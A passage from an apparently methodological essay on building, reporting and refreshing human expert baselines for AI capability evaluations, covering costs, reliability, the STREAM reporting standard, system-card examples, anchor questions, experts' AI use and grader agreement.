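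Every task in the pool gets some attempts in the first round, so the company knows roughly how hard each one is. It can then tell whether an engineer's retest score fell because the tasks were harder.

The table uses TasteVal's pay rate of $119 an hour for everyone, including the people who write the tasks.

| Stage | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Screen 40 candidates for 4 hours each | 160 | $19,000 |
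| Give 12 engineers 2 hours of practice | 24 | $2,900 |
| Score 12 engineers for 20 hours each | 240 | $28,600 |
| Retest 6 engineers for 10 hours each | 60 | $7,100 |
| Write and check 57 tasks at 6 hours each | 342 | $40,700 |
| Total | 826 | $98,300 |

Bonuses, recruitment and computing would add to this cost. Expert runs in TasteVal took a median of 67 hours of work and cost $9,123 on average, so all 24 cost about $219,000. The hypothetical baseline would cost about as much as 11 of those runs.

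If scores vary as much as in the earlier 40-question example, the 12-task screening has a reliability of about 0.47. If all 40 candidates average 55%, the best 12 will average about 72% in the screening but only 63% on the new tasks. If the company used the screening scores as its baseline, a model that scores 67% would look 5 points worse than these engineers when it is 4 points better.

This study couldn't confirm such a small lead, since it would have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about 12 points. The retest is less sensitive. It would reliably detect only a change of about 13 points, enough to catch a serious problem but not a slow decline. Retesting all 12 engineers would lower the detectable change to just under 10 points and cost another $7,100.

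### What STREAM asks developers to report

STREAM, the reporting standard that McCaslin and colleagues proposed in August 2025, has 28 items, five of which cover baselines. Developers get partial credit for meeting an item's minimum requirements and full credit for giving more detail.

| Item | Minimum | Full credit also requires |
|---|---|---|
| Human sample | Number of people and their qualifications | How the developer recruited them, and any likely bias |
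| Human scores | A suitable summary figure | Its uncertainty, the reason for choosing it, and differences from the model's test |
| Human conditions | Time allowed and resources available | Incentives, time actually spent, and problems such as poor motivation |
| Reason for having no baseline | A brief justification | Supporting details, such as the estimated cost |
| Substitute for a baseline | Another way to interpret the model's score | Why it is valid, and the main doubts about it |

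Developers have to put details of a human baseline in the model's own report, even if another document already contains them. Good reasons for having no baseline include cost, legal limits, safety, and evidence that weaker models already far exceed experts. One possible substitute is a score that a panel of specialists agrees would be worrying. McCaslin and colleagues warn against relying on comparisons with other models, because each new model may look unremarkable beside the last one even as the series becomes dangerous.

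None of the five items covers when people took the test or whether anyone retested them. A developer could therefore get full credit for an old baseline that nobody has checked. Requiring the test date would add almost no work for developers.

### How well do system cards meet the standard?

Google DeepMind's 2025 report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model's chemical and biological scores only with those of earlier Gemini models. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* added published expert scores and found that the model beat the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly level on the other three. But borrowed baselines often have problems like the one in this comparison, where the experts had taken a harder version of one test and had to pick every correct answer instead of just one.

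Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 handles human baselines differently from test to test. On a virology test, it compares the model's score of 0.58 with an expert average of 0.221. The section on this test doesn't give the number of experts, their qualifications or their time limit, and refers readers to earlier system cards for details. The section therefore meets STREAM's minimum for reporting scores but not for describing the sample or conditions.

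Anthropic had also updated how it runs the virology test. Claude Opus 5 beat Claude Mythos 5 by 0.59 to 0.56 on the old version and lost by 0.55 to 0.59 on the new one, while the human score stayed at 0.221. Changes this small don't matter when the models are so far ahead of the human baseline, but they could change the result if the scores were close.

The baseline for a task about designing RNA sequences is much better. The biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics has given this task to 57 people since 2018, drawn from what Anthropic calls the leading edge of the American job market in the field. They were told to spend no more than two to three hours on it, and the models had two hours of tool use. Dyno graded both with the same rubric. Anthropic compares the models with the 75th-percentile human score and the best human score, so readers can see which of these each model has passed.

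This baseline is weakened by its span of about eight years. The software available to participants improved greatly in that time, and recent participants may have had help from AI. Results by year would show whether participants' performance has changed.

Anthropic states that no human baseline is available for a test of predicting which altered virus shells will assemble, and uses an existing protein model as the reference. STREAM asks for both a substitute and an explanation of why there is no human baseline, but Anthropic provides only the substitute.

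Readers could ask STREAM's questions about other kinds of test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model beat a human baseline for efficient play on 96% of levels in the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-3, "effectively reaching human parity". The benchmark's human testers were members of the public, so the result isn't evidence of parity with experts.

### Refreshing a frozen baseline

A human score can go out of date because experts get better or worse, or because the test now contains different questions. Evaluators can tell these causes apart with anchor questions, which appear in both the old and new tests.

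Suppose that 20 experts averaged 60% on a 100-question test in 2024, and also 60% on a subset of 30 unpublished questions. In 2026 the evaluator recruits 20 new experts by the same rules and gives them those 30 questions and 70 new ones. They average 66% on the 30 old questions and 58% on the new ones.

1. On identical questions, the score rose from 60% to 66%, so the 2026 experts are 6 points better.
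2. The 2026 experts scored 8 points lower on the new questions than on the anchors, so the new questions are 8 points harder.
3. Together these changes explain the fall from 60% to 58%.

Without anchors, the evaluator would see only the 2-point fall and might conclude that experts had hardly changed.

The 6-point improvement could still be luck. With the same variation as in the earlier examples, its standard error is 3.8 points, mostly because different people took the test each time. If the original 20 experts retook the test, the standard error could be as low as 2.1 points, because the differences in skill between them would cancel. But they might remember the questions. To avoid this, an evaluator can give each expert only part of the test in the first round and save the rest for the second.

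If the budget allows, it is best to test both returning experts, to see whether individuals have changed, and new recruits, to see whether the profession has.

Anchors can also become easier or harder. A question about an obscure technique gets easier once textbooks cover it. If scores on one anchor rise by 30 points while scores on the others rise by about 5, the evaluator should probably drop that anchor, following a rule set in advance. Old questions may have leaked into AI training data, so the evaluator should use the anchors only to link the human scores, and compare the model with the experts on the new questions.

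Anchors don't work for forecasting questions because anyone can look up the answers once the events have happened. ForecastBench therefore has to use AI models to link its 2024 human score to the present.

Retesting can also show that a published score depended on the test conditions. *HumanVQA* tested new people on samples from three benchmarks with published human scores. On Winoground, they scored 87.5% in the best condition, close to the published 89.5%. On V\*, they scored 60.6%, compared with the published 99%. The V\* questions are about small details in large images, which people may not have been able to make out on a fixed-size display. The published score may still be right, but it is a poor guide to what people can do without zooming in.

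### Experts who use AI during the test

If experts secretly use AI, the baseline no longer measures how well people perform unaided. Suppose experts average 60% on their own, a model scores 80%, and a quarter of the experts copy the model's answers. The human average rises to 65%, and the model's lead shrinks from 20 points to 15.

Veniamin Veselovsky and colleagues estimated in 2023 that about 30% of online workers used language models on a summarizing task when they had no instructions about using them. Asking workers not to use the models and making it harder to copy and paste text cut that share by about half. Experts may be more honest than anonymous online workers, but AI is now far more useful, and a bonus for high scores makes cheating more tempting.

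Supervised sessions are the most reliable safeguard against prohibited AI use. They are practical for a test that takes a few hours, but hardly for TasteVal, which took the median expert 67 hours and banned AI help with designing experiments and interpreting results. For tests that long, evaluators can record participants' screens, with their consent, and ask them afterward whether they used AI, promising to pay them even if they did.

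### Does working with AI weaken unaided skill?

Even experts who follow the rules may perform differently after months of working with AI. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) looked for this effect at four colonoscopy centers in Poland that, at the end of 2021, introduced AI that highlights possible growths. They compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI in the three months before and the three months after the introduction. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

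Before the centers introduced AI, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients. Afterward, when working without AI, they found at least one in 22.4% of 648 patients, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The drop is unlikely to be pure chance, but the study can't show that AI caused it. The study had no comparison group of centers that never adopted AI. The number of colonoscopies in the study also rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those with AI, so doctors may have been busier. The detection rate with AI in the second period was 25.3%, no higher than the unaided rate had been before, which could mean that the later patients had fewer adenomas.

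Loss of skill is still plausible enough that evaluators should record how often each expert uses AI at work. If unaided experts get worse, a model's lead over them will grow even if the model doesn't improve. An evaluator who sees only the gap could mistake this for AI progress.

### Should the baseline be experts with AI?

The right baseline depends on the claim. If the claim compares a model's abilities with those of the human mind, experts should work unaided. But an employer deciding whether to replace its engineers with a model should compare the model with engineers who use AI, because that is what the employer would otherwise have.

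AI help can also change who counts as an expert. In an exercise described in Anthropic's system card, five biologists with PhDs each worked with an expert in language models to plan a defense against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Two of the biologists were plant disease specialists and three were general microbiologists. The plant disease specialists' teams scored slightly higher overall, but graders couldn't reliably tell their plans from the generalists', and the best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure. Five teams are too few to measure the specialists' remaining advantage, but it was clearly not large on this task.

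A baseline of experts with AI goes out of date faster than an unaided one, because the experts' scores improve with every new model. It is also hard to beat if the experts can use the model under test, since they can submit its answers. The most informative design tests the same experts with and without AI, as one of the medical studies did, and reports the model's score beside both.

### Experts as graders

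When a task has no answer key, experts often have to grade the answers, and their disagreements affect the measured gap between the model and the human baseline. An evaluator should have at least two experts grade the same answers without knowing who wrote them, and measure how well they agree.

Simple agreement can be misleading because graders sometimes agree by chance. Suppose two graders each pass 80 out of 100 answers and give the same verdict on 74 of the 100. If both had passed 80% of the answers at random, they would still have agreed on about 68. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance, which here gives (74 − 68) / (100 − 68), or about 0.19. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. For ratings on a scale, the usual measure is the intraclass correlation, which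 estimates the share of variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the answers.

*Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis* (Yao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a package of research instructions helped AI agents plan a lung cancer study. Two experts rated 21 plans on a seven-point scale. Plans written with the package scored 0.39 points higher, but the experts' ratings of the same plan differed by 0.67 points on average. The intraclass correlation was −0.15, which is effectively no agreement. The plans may have been about equally good, in which case even careful graders couldn't rank them consistently. The researchers work for the company behind the package, but they call their result only exploratory.

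Low agreement between graders makes a real gap between human and AI answers harder to detect. If the intraclass correlation is 0.3, an evaluator with one grader per answer needs about 3.3 times as many answers as with perfect grading. Averaging five graders per answer reduces this to about 1.5 times. But extra graders don't remove a bias they share, such as a preference for long answers. Every grader should see the same mix of human and AI answers, because some graders are stricter than others.

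An average can also hide a serious disagreement. When chemistry experts rated Mythos 5.1's help with weapons scenarios from 0 to 4, two gave it a 3, meaning it was comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and another gave it a 0. An average of 2 would describe none of their views. Anthropic sensibly plotted each expert's rating.

### What to keep on a small budget

Many evaluators don't have the resources to do all of this, but the steps that take the least work are among the most useful. Stating the target population, recording the conditions and publishing individual scores take almost no effort. Scoring people on held-out tasks also adds little work for evaluators who already screen candidates, because they only have to set some tasks aside. The retest is the easiest step to drop if the baseline will be used only once.

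In the imagined evaluation, the company needs the 45 main tasks to test the model anyway. If it skipped the screening and the retest, and tested eight engineers instead of 12, their time would cost about $21,000 instead of $58,000. The company would lose little precision, since the smallest gap the study could detect would rise only from 12 points to about 14. But it could no longer claim that the engineers were especially good, only that they had three years' experience.

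Cost is a much stronger objection for long tasks. Retesting six of TasteVal's experts would have added about $55,000. Companies that use the same test could share the cost. For example, the spring 2025 reports from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all used versions of the same virology test, so one carefully checked baseline could have served all three.

Some baselines aren't worth refreshing. A better human sample probably wouldn't change the conclusion that Mythos 5.1 is ahead on the virology test. Anthropic no longer runs many of its automated tests of AI research, because recent models have exceeded the best human scores on them. Money for new baselines is better spent on tests where the model and the humans are only a few points apart and a safety decision depends on which scores higher.
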